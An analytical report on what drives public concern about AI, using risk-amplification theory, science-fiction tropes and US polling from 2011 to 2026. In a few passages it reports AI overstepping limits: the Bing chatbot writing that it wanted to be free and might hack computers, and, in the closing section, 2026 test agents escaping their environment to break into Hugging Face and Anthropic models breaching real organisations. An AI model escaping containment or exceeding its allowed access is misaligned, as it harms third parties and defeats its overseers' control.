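Watson spoke to millions of television viewers in 2011 without any recorded rise in worry, so a machine needs more than language to frighten people. The narrower explanation is that people worry when a machine's language suggests it has intentions, and this fits Watson fairly easily. Watson gave answers of a few words and didn't talk about its own wishes, so viewers saw a lot of knowledge but very little sign of intentions.

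Cicero wrote fluently and appeared to have intentions, but the people who negotiated with it thought it was human, and few others heard about it. It would be a serious counterexample if millions of people had read those conversations and had not become concerned.

LaMDA is a harder case because its conversations reached a large audience, and many readers could see why Lemoine thought it was sentient. Supporters of the narrower explanation can reply that LaMDA seemed to have feelings but no plans against anyone. That leaves the Bing chatbot as the only well-known case from this period that clearly fits their explanation, and GPT-4 came out less than a month after Roose published his conversation with the chatbot.

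## Films, fiction and whether an advance fits a danger story

Perhaps a new AI system alarms people only when it resembles a danger story they already know. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and might hack into computers, nobody had to explain to readers why that could be dangerous, because films have told that story for decades. An article about the shapes of proteins brings no such story to mind.

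This is plausible because most people can't judge from a technical description where an AI system might lead, and a familiar plot gives them an answer.

### Four hopes and four fears

The Royal Society traces stories about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear.

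| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets us live much longer | Inhumanity: we lose our identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease: AI frees us from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs us any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils our desires | Alienation: we stop needing one another |
| Dominance: AI gives us power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Cave and Dihal argue, roughly, that each hope turns into its fear when people lose control of the technology or of what it does to their lives. But the machine itself takes over only in an uprising. In the other three cases, it could do exactly what people asked and still leave them without jobs, friends or a sense of who they are.

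In a lecture, Dihal explains why the hopeful stories go wrong so easily. We imagine machines with the humanlike qualities they would need to give us what we want, but those qualities would also let them refuse.

Before GPT-3 came out, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested how familiar these stories were in Britain in *Scary Robots*. They surveyed 1,078 people and asked those who had heard of AI about the eight ideas. About 44% had come across the idea that AI might make computers "more powerful than us", the survey's version of an uprising. It concerned 45% and excited 7%, and 30% thought it likely to come true. More people (55%) had come across obsolescence, and it concerned slightly more (51%).

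The uprising question only roughly measures whether people knew the plot, since it doesn't mention machines attacking anyone. Someone could have seen the *Terminator* films and not recognised the story from that description.

### How a harmless event can cause alarm

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation probably killed nobody, but the accident led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and enormous costs for the industry. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why an event that experts consider minor can have such large effects.

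On their account, everyone who passes on news of a danger changes it. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends pick out some details, drop others and add their own interpretation. Repetition alone can increase alarm, and so can public disagreement among experts or dramatic claims, such as the reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the Three Mile Island reactor. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain and amplified the risk as they did so.

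How people then respond can also do damage. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but then people around the world cut their consumption of the cheese by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it.

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the affect heuristic, argued that people judge an event partly by its signal value, meaning what it suggests about the future. A train crash can kill many people without alarming the public, because people understand trains and don't take one crash as a sign of worse to come. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may alarm them much more if they conclude that the people in charge don't understand the technology or can't control it.

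The Bing conversation could have worked the same way. It injured nobody, but a reader might have taken it as a sign that Microsoft had released something it didn't understand. A danger story might then have helped the reader imagine a later version that could do what this one only wrote about. Other journalists would have repeated the most sinister lines, and Microsoft's decision to shorten conversations would have suggested that the company was worried too.

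Most of the advances in this comparison fit Slovic's idea of high-signal events poorly because they weren't accidents. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess, as its builders wanted. Slides from Decision Research, Slovic's institute, list the chemical leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as high-signal events, all of which involved a technology failing.

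Kasperson and colleagues also allow for the opposite process, in which society plays down a danger, as with smoking and radon gas in homes. Their account can therefore describe either panic or indifference about Deep Blue, but it couldn't have predicted which would happen. They acknowledged this, calling it a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a full theory.

A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, adds that it has never been clear whether the talk about a risk is supposed to grow or the risk itself. The question is especially awkward for AI because experts disagree about how large the risk is.

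### Do science fiction fans think differently about AI?

If films taught people to fear AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction might support it less. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for this difference among the 1,936 Americans who had taken part in the March 2020 experiment with pictures of film robots. They interviewed 1,205 of the participants again that autumn and measured support for AI on the same scale from 0 to 4.

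Watching more science fiction was not clearly related to support for AI in March or to changes in support by the autumn. But people who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than people who rarely did, after adjusting for their earlier views and other differences. News stories at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger.

Science fiction seemed to matter only when combined with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicted for the autumn.

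| Watched science fiction | Rarely followed technology news | Followed it nearly every day | Rarely talked about technology | Talked about it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Nearly every day | 2.40 | 2.89 | 2.65 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who also followed the news supported AI most, perhaps because the coverage made friendly fictional machines seem realistic and murderous ones far-fetched. Fans who often talked about technology became much less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest this is because frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones.

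The 1.77 figure describes an unusual group. The average person watched science fiction and discussed technology only a few times a month, so the figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that the effects keep growing at the same rate. Adding the combinations to the model increased the share of variation in people's views that it explained by less than one percentage point.

Few people seem to think of films first. When the researchers asked what came to mind when people heard "artificial intelligence", 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% mentioned a danger of any kind. Only 56 of the 1,936 people mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world. Most of the students in Obozintsev's experiment had mentioned a threat to humanity, so they were probably unusual, or her other questions had suggested the idea. Americans who thought of science fiction were no less supportive of AI than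 others, but those who thought of a danger were less supportive.

All this is evidence against the idea that watching films makes people hostile to AI, but it doesn't refute the danger story explanation. Someone who hasn't watched science fiction for years may still know what the Terminator is. If nearly everyone knows the plot, comparing fans with other people can't show what difference knowing it makes. The survey also counted watching *Star Trek*, which has a helpful android, the same as watching *The Terminator*, and it measured support rather than worry.

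### HAL could play chess too

A more serious problem for the explanation is that people knew the frightening stories long before most of these advances. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, beats an astronaut at chess and later kills him. Longreads (2015) mentions the androids of *Westworld* (1973), which "went crazy and started killing", and *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer that plays games almost starts a nuclear war. *The Terminator* followed in 1984. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, audiences had known the story of a chess-playing computer that kills for almost 30 years.

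A lack of stories about dangerous AI can't explain why later advances raised little concern either. Ken Jennings joked about computer overlords on the night he lost to Watson, and his audience understood the joke. In 2015, five years before GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, Sean Jones wrote in *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* that reporters had turned from what AI was doing to the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence, which he called a staple of science fiction.

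Defenders of the explanation can reply that an event has to fit the plot closely. HAL is frightening because it decides for itself to kill, and it runs the whole ship the astronauts live in. So to frighten people, a real machine may have to act on its own, do many things, and be able to affect the people who hear about it. Deep Blue met none of these conditions. It moved only on its turn, and a person had to move the piece for it. It could only play chess, and nobody but Kasparov had anything to lose from its moves.

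AlphaFold also has none of the features of a danger story. It predicts a protein's shape when a scientist gives it a sequence, it can do nothing else, and most people will never encounter it.

An image generator can affect almost anyone, because a stranger can use it to fake a photograph of them. But it only makes pictures, and only on request. By this test, it should cause some worry about fakes and very little about machines taking over, which is roughly what happened.

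ChatGPT could write essays, computer code and legal letters, and anyone could use it or receive something written with it. It is harder to say whether it acted on its own. In ordinary use, it waited for a question and answered it. The Bing chatbot, which used similar technology, at least wrote as though it had plans. The AI agents that escaped from their test environments in 2026 fit a danger story much better than either chatbot.

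These conditions apply to the uprising story, and other stories have different ones. A machine can make someone's job obsolete without having goals of its own, and illustrators were angry at programs that acted only when prompted. The fit test should therefore predict existential concern better than it predicts the general concern that Pew measures. Some of the 2023 rise in Pew's figure may have come from people who were worried about their jobs rather than about a machine like HAL.

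South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo is hard to explain this way. AlphaGo fits the plot no better than Deep Blue, yet some Koreans interviewed about the match saw AlphaGo as a future threat to their existence. They may have been thinking of what its successors could do, as Slovic's idea would suggest. But if imagined successors count, Deep Blue could have fit the plot too.

### Making the test harder to pass

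We can easily design a test that ChatGPT passes and Deep Blue fails because we already know that concern rose after ChatGPT and not after Deep Blue. The conditions are also vague enough to explain the opposite result. If ChatGPT had left everyone calm, we could say that it never acted on its own, and if Deep Blue had caused a panic, we could point out that HAL played chess. Almost any AI system will also match at least one of the four fears.

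To test the explanation fairly, researchers would need to make their predictions before each major release. People who haven't seen any recent polls could read a plain description of the system and score it on the three conditions. Researchers would then publish the scores, the poll question they expected to change and how large a change would count. The explanation would be weakened if a high-scoring system left the answers unchanged or a low-scoring one raised concern.

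One correct prediction would prove little, because someone guessing at random which of five releases would raise concern most would be right a fifth of the time. Ranking all five correctly would be much stronger evidence, since a random guess would be right only once in 120 times. But companies now release new systems so often that several would come out between one poll and the next.

An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could write eight descriptions of the same imaginary system, one for each combination of whether it acts on its own or waits for instructions, whether it is general or narrow, and whether it can affect the reader. They would give each participant one description at random and ask how worried that person was about AI.

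If each condition adds a little worry, the description with all three should produce roughly the sum of their separate effects. Under the fit explanation, people should worry little until all three conditions are present, and then much more. The experiments with Corion, the fictional assistant, tested only the first condition, autonomy, which raised perceived harm a little by itself. This slightly favours simple addition, although participants may have assumed, without being told, that Corion was general and could affect them.

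## Reasoning models and the levelling of concern after 2023

The more kinds of work an AI system can do, and the longer it can work on its own, the better it fits a story about AI danger. Systems improved greatly in both respects after GPT-4, yet Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both August 2023 and June 2026.

### How o1 learned to reason

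OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models could also solve a problem step by step if asked, but they had learned to do so mainly by imitating human writing, which rarely includes the writer's false starts. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial and error that DeepMind used for AlphaGo.

OpenAI kept most of the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method when it released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. The model writes a batch of solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each solution then gets a score that compares it with the rest of the batch:

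$$A = \frac{r - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right solutions score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the text of high-scoring solutions more likely. If solutions that include a check are right more often, the model learns to check its work without anyone teaching it to.

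A reasoning model also does better with more computing time for each problem. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. o1's score rose to 83% when it made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The preview version available to customers scored lower than o1.

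Progress continued after o1. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete half of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit its tasks can reliably measure. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people can do, GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026.

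### A flat line and a dip

Pew's figure was 51% in August 2024, a month before o1's preview, and 50% in June 2025, when reasoning models had been available for nine months. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that it returned to 52% a year later.

That last rise, of two points, is too small to count as a change. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 poll, which covered 5,023 people with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The 2026 poll covered 3,488 people with a margin of 1.8 points. The margin on the difference is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as two points about one time in ten.

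Existential concern showed a different trend. YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race several times since April 2023. The table combines respondents who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date of poll | Concerned | Some models released since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | GPT-4 Turbo |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | GPT-4o, o1's preview |
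| March 2025 | 37% | o1, DeepSeek R1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | o3, Claude 4 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 |

Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that concern about extinction fell from 43% a year before o1's preview to 36% shortly after it. This 7-point drop is probably real, since the margin of error for the change is 3.6 points by the simple formula, or perhaps 4.6 allowing for weighting. Concern later rose again, also by more than chance would easily produce.

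The polls differ in ways that could account for a point or two. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in its first poll, while YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) surveyed about 1,100 adult citizens each. In the first poll, YouGov also mentioned an open letter warning of "profound risks" just before the question, which might have primed people to worry. But YouGov asked again days later without that introduction, and the result was still 46%. A poll from early 2026 that found 41% doesn't belong in the series, because YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI.

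Pew may have missed a similar dip in general concern, since YouGov's two lowest readings came between Pew's polls of August 2024 and June 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. This is some evidence that concern eased after 2023 and then returned, rather than levelling off.

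### Worries that grew

Other measures rose well above their earlier levels, especially those about jobs. A Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found one of the largest increases.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
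| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024) | 47% (June 2025) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good (ages 18–29 only) | 27% (2024) | 47% (2026) |

The YouGov figure barely moved after its jump and stood at 46% in spring 2026. On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only four. The rest of the increase came from people making up their minds, as fewer had no answer.

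People's worry about their own jobs grew less consistently. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 35% of workers were concerned that AI might cause them to lose their job or some of their hours. In 2026, YouGov asked a slightly broader question that also mentioned pay, and 36% were concerned. Quinnipiac, however, found that the share of workers concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Perhaps many people expect the jobs lost to AI to be mostly other people's.

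Opposition to data centres also rose sharply in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys taken four months apart, with 1,241 people answering both. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. People can evidently come to oppose something AI companies are doing without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself.

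### DeepSeek R1 as a story about money and China

R1 caused more public excitement than o1 had. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, and it came close to o1 in mathematics and coding. The company had earlier said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, a tiny sum by the standards of American AI companies. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

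On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day. Investors worried that Nvidia might sell fewer chips if a model as good as DeepSeek's R1 needed so few. President Trump called R1's release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Italy's privacy regulator soon ordered a block on DeepSeek's app because of how it handled personal data.

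Some specialists argued that if a fairly small company could release a free model that matched a leading reasoning model, governments might struggle to control who had such models, and anyone could try to remove their safeguards. But the best-known reactions were about share prices and Chinese competition. Many people in America seemed more afraid of falling behind in AI than of the technology itself, as South Korea's government had after AlphaGo.

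YouGov measured existential concern at 36% in a poll that ended seven weeks before R1's release, and at 37% in March. With samples of this size, this rough comparison could easily miss a rise of four points, but it rules out a jump like the one Pew recorded in 2023, unless concern rose after the release and fell back by March.

### What Reddit users discussed

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined what Reddit users wrote when companies released new models. The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums, dated October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to find posts that named a chatbot, its underlying model or the company behind it, to classify the attitude towards it as positive, neutral or negative, and to sort posts by theme, such as coding or censorship. They then compared equal periods before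 and after each release.

| Release | What users discussed more afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Features from the launch demonstration, such as live voice conversation, that they couldn't use yet |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Errors and downtime, censorship of political topics, comparisons with rival models |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Reliability, the bot's personality and the politics of its owner, Elon Musk |
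| Claude 4 (May 2025) | Using it to write and automate software |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | The removal of GPT-4o, which some saw as a companion, and a feeling that quality had dropped |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Smaller complaints, as the anger over GPT-5 faded |

R1 produced the largest negative shift, with the share of negative posts rising by 16 points, mainly because so many new users couldn't access it. Posts that mentioned only R1 or DeepSeek rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it. The detailed analysis covered the eight releases with the most distinctive changes in sentiment, and o1 wasn't among them.

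Users treated new models as changes to a product they relied on, and complained when it got worse. The danger of AI escaping control was not one of the main themes of discussion. That would explain why a release can cause uproar on Reddit without affecting polls about risk.

However, the study probably underestimated talk of danger. The researchers set their software to look for how users "perceive and use" language models, and most of the forums were about particular products, so someone worried about extinction would be more likely to post elsewhere. Reddit's chatbot enthusiasts are also a poor sample of the public, as the researchers acknowledge.

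### Novelty fatigue

One explanation for the flat polls is novelty fatigue. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, another model with better test scores may have seemed like a routine product update, even to people who were still worried about AI.

Growing attention to AI suggests that people have not tired of it. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Kennedy and colleagues. More people thought AI's importance had been understated (36%) than exaggerated (21%). In YouGov's 2026 poll, which let people choose several feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 11% "indifferent". On Reddit, neutral posts about OpenAI became rarer over three years while negative ones became more common.

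Fatigue is a particularly poor explanation of young adults' attitudes. The share of under-30s who had heard a lot about AI rose from a third to 62% in three years, faster than among the oldest adults. They should have been among the first to tire of the subject, but their concern rose more than any other age group's.

People may still be tired in the weaker sense that they keep a worry but rarely act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but just 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, since someone who ranks the cost of living and health care first may still care about AI. But the poll suggests that a lot of existential concern is too weak to outrank everyday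 problems.

### A ceiling on concern

Concern may have levelled off after August 2023 because everyone inclined to worry had already started. Between December 2022 and that August, the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

Concern still had plenty of room to grow. In June 2026, 37% of Americans were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ceiling explanation works only if nothing would have made these people more concerned. Young adults show that many could change their minds, since the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% in three years.

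Pew's question doesn't measure how concerned people are, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. YouGov's question about extinction does measure degrees of concern. The share who were very concerned was 19% in April 2023 and 18% three years later, so existential worry doesn't seem to have intensified among people who already had it. Annenberg's surveys cover only 2026, so they can't show whether other worries intensified.

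### Gains that most people couldn't see

Reasoning models improved most in mathematics and programming, which few people need a chatbot for. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they clearly preferred o1-preview for programming and mathematics but not for some writing tasks. Someone who used it to write an email might have noticed only that it took longer than the older model. Most of the tasks METR uses to test models are also software work.

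Public opinion about what AI can do supports this explanation. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 how AI compares with people at tasks such as driving and giving medical advice. For several of these tasks, the share who thought AI was worse fell by five to seven points. Most of the change was towards thinking AI was about as good as people, and the share who thought it was better barely rose.

In spring 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at creating software, and 26% thought it was better at scientific research. When asked how AI would compare in ten years, only slightly more expected it to be better, at 37% and 28%. People who expected so little progress over a decade probably hadn't noticed how much there had been in the previous three years. Many also had little contact with AI, as only 23% used it regularly in February 2026, according to an Economist/YouGov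 poll (2026).

But people might not have worried more even if they had noticed the improvements. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users are presumably the most likely to notice improvements, although people who dislike AI may avoid using it.

The comparison also reversed when YouGov asked about extinction in April 2023. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain much of that gap, since younger people use AI more and YouGov found twice as much concern about extinction among under-30s as among people aged 65 and over. On this evidence, greater visibility might have raised concern about extinction while lowering other kinds of concern.

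### Opposite movements by age and party

Pew's breakdown by age shows that large groups moved in opposite directions while the national average stayed flat. The table gives the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
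| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

Under-30s are about a fifth of American adults, so their 13-point rise added roughly 2.6 points to the national figure. People aged 50 to 64 are about a quarter, and their fall lowered it by about three points. The smaller changes in the other groups also nearly cancel out.

These changes are too large to be sampling error. In 2025 the margin of error was 4.2 points for under-30s and 3.1 for people aged 50 to 64. Scaling those up for the smaller 2026 sample, and assuming the 2023 poll was no more precise, gives a margin of error on the change of about seven points for the younger group and five for the older.

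The share of people aged 50 to 64 who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so most of those who left the "concerned" group must now feel equally concerned and excited. Most of this age group still expected AI to lead to fewer jobs (72%, up from 69% in 2024).

Concern among under-30s began to rise between August 2024 and June 2025, when o1 and R1 came out, so reasoning models could have worried young adults without changing the national figure. A poor outlook for first jobs is at least as plausible a cause. In McClain and Park's figures, the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found a similar increase, from 62% to 75%, in a single year. Better models may have contributed to that fear, but the polls can't separate their effect from the effect of what young people heard about hiring.

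Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI fell by nine points among Republicans, to 50%, and rose by five among Democrats, to 51%, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025) in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A Republican president took office in January 2025, and a few months later 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Some people's answers about AI may therefore depend partly on who is in charge of it.

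Individuals change their answers even when the average doesn't. Annenberg panel members' answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Some of that movement comes from people answering carelessly or hesitating between two options. But the total in a poll can stay at 52% while many people become frightened of AI and a similar number calm down.

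## Incidents and expert warnings as the events that move concern

Pew's average stayed flat through three years of rapid progress, so most people apparently don't become more worried each time a model gets better. Perhaps it takes something more direct to worry them, such as damage done by an AI system or a warning from someone whose judgment they trust. If so, Deep Blue and AlphaFold didn't raise concern because both worked as intended and hardly any well-known people warned the public.

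Surveys about self-driving cars offer some evidence that incidents raise concern. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association surveyed drivers the following month, and 73% said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. The cars hadn't become much more capable in those months, so the crash is a likely cause. But the figure had been 78% in early 2017, so fear was only returning towards its earlier level.

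### What counts as a focusing event

Political scientists call a crash like that a focusing event. In the best-known definition, from Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm may come, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to deal with it quietly.

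The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 met all of these conditions. After failing for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law, Congress passed one in 1990.

Birkland argued that an event rarely has this effect unless organised groups are ready to use it. Environmental campaigners had wanted a stricter law long before the tanker ran aground. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists pressed for safer buildings. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group of experts pressed for change, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

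He judged an event's effect by what Congress and the newspapers discussed, so his theory is mainly about attention. An incident could fill the front pages and lead to hearings without making the average person more afraid.

### Why attention fades, and when laws pass

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described what usually happens to public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

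1. The problem exists and specialists are worried, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
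5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes created during the second stage usually carry on.

Downs expected this pattern with problems that directly hurt only a minority and come from something that benefits many others. AI arguably fits. The dip in existential concern after 2023 looks like his fourth stage, when public interest declines. But the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI kept growing, so worry seems to have faded even though attention did not.

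In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that attention leads to a law only when officials see a problem, have a workable proposal and find the politics favourable at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so people with a proposal have to prepare it beforehand and wait. Kingdon also thought that a disaster seldom puts a new subject on the agenda by itself, and is more likely to confirm a worry that people already had.

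### Whether a product launch counts

ChatGPT's launch doesn't meet most of Birkland's conditions. It injured nobody, and its effects didn't fall on any particular town or group. The public and officials didn't learn of it at the same time, since even many OpenAI employees missed it. It arguably suggested greater harm to come, but the same could be said of Deep Blue's win, which prompted a columnist to write "Be Afraid".

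Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who studied tweets about ChatGPT, use a much looser definition. They count events that are "sudden or staged", including press conferences and product launches. They argue that accidents draw attention to a technology's risks, while impressive feats draw attention to its potential, and that either can get people arguing about what the technology means. They describe ChatGPT's release as "a ritualized moment of publicity", designed to create a spectacle, although the launch was quiet.

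The looser definition makes sense for a study of who joins a discussion and when, but it can't explain why people worried more after ChatGPT than after earlier advances. IBM staged Deep Blue's match and Watson's quiz show appearance far more carefully than OpenAI staged ChatGPT, so both would also count as focusing events.

### The warnings of 2023

GPT-4 drew more public warnings about the dangers of AI from prominent people than earlier advances had. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early work on neural networks, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. At the end of May the heads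 of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

All this happened between Pew's polls of December 2022 and August 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. The timing fits the idea that warnings matter, and explains why concern had hardly changed twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the warnings had been issued.

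Other polls fit this pattern less well. In January 2023, two months before the letter, Monmouth had already found that 55% of Americans were worried about human survival. In April, YouGov's first results on extinction were the same whether or not it mentioned the letter beforehand. Most people may have already heard about the letter, or hearing about it may have made little difference.

Famous people had also warned the public before the 2023 letter. In late 2014 Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. A Monmouth poll the following year found 44% worried that AI threatened human survival, but nobody had asked the question earlier, so the effect of those warnings is unknown. Readers of the 2023 letter could open ChatGPT, whereas people who read Hawking's remarks in 2014 had no impressive AI program at home to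 compare them with. Public concern may depend on having both a warning that makes AI frightening and a visible capability that makes the warning believable.

### What local officials thought

If focusing events mainly affect policymakers, their opinions should also have changed in 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, asking the same questions both times (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

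| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |

The 20-point rise in pessimism is more than three times the margin of error, which is about six points by the simple formula. It is also larger than the rise Pew found among the public, although the questions differ too much for a close comparison. Officials in both parties became more willing to regulate, and the increase was largest among Republicans.

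These officials had little expertise in AI. In the survey, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it, and 57% thought they probably wouldn't have to make any in the next few years. Many had presumably formed their views from the same news as everyone else, so their answers may reflect the 2023 debate's effect on well-connected citizens more than its effect on AI policy.

Lawmakers with more power also became more active. According to Hatz and colleagues, AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law. Congress passed no comprehensive law on AI. In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised a problem but didn't yet have a proposal that enough of them could accept.

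The survey can't separate the effects of the open letters from those of the AI systems, because the image generators, ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 all reached the public between the two rounds or just as the first was taking place. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences, but they expect support for regulation to jump again as AI advances, a prediction that makes no mention of accidents.

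### The breach and the warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 come closer to what Birkland had in mind. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. At first neither company knew what the agents had done, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

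Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted at the end of July that its models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests that were set up wrongly.

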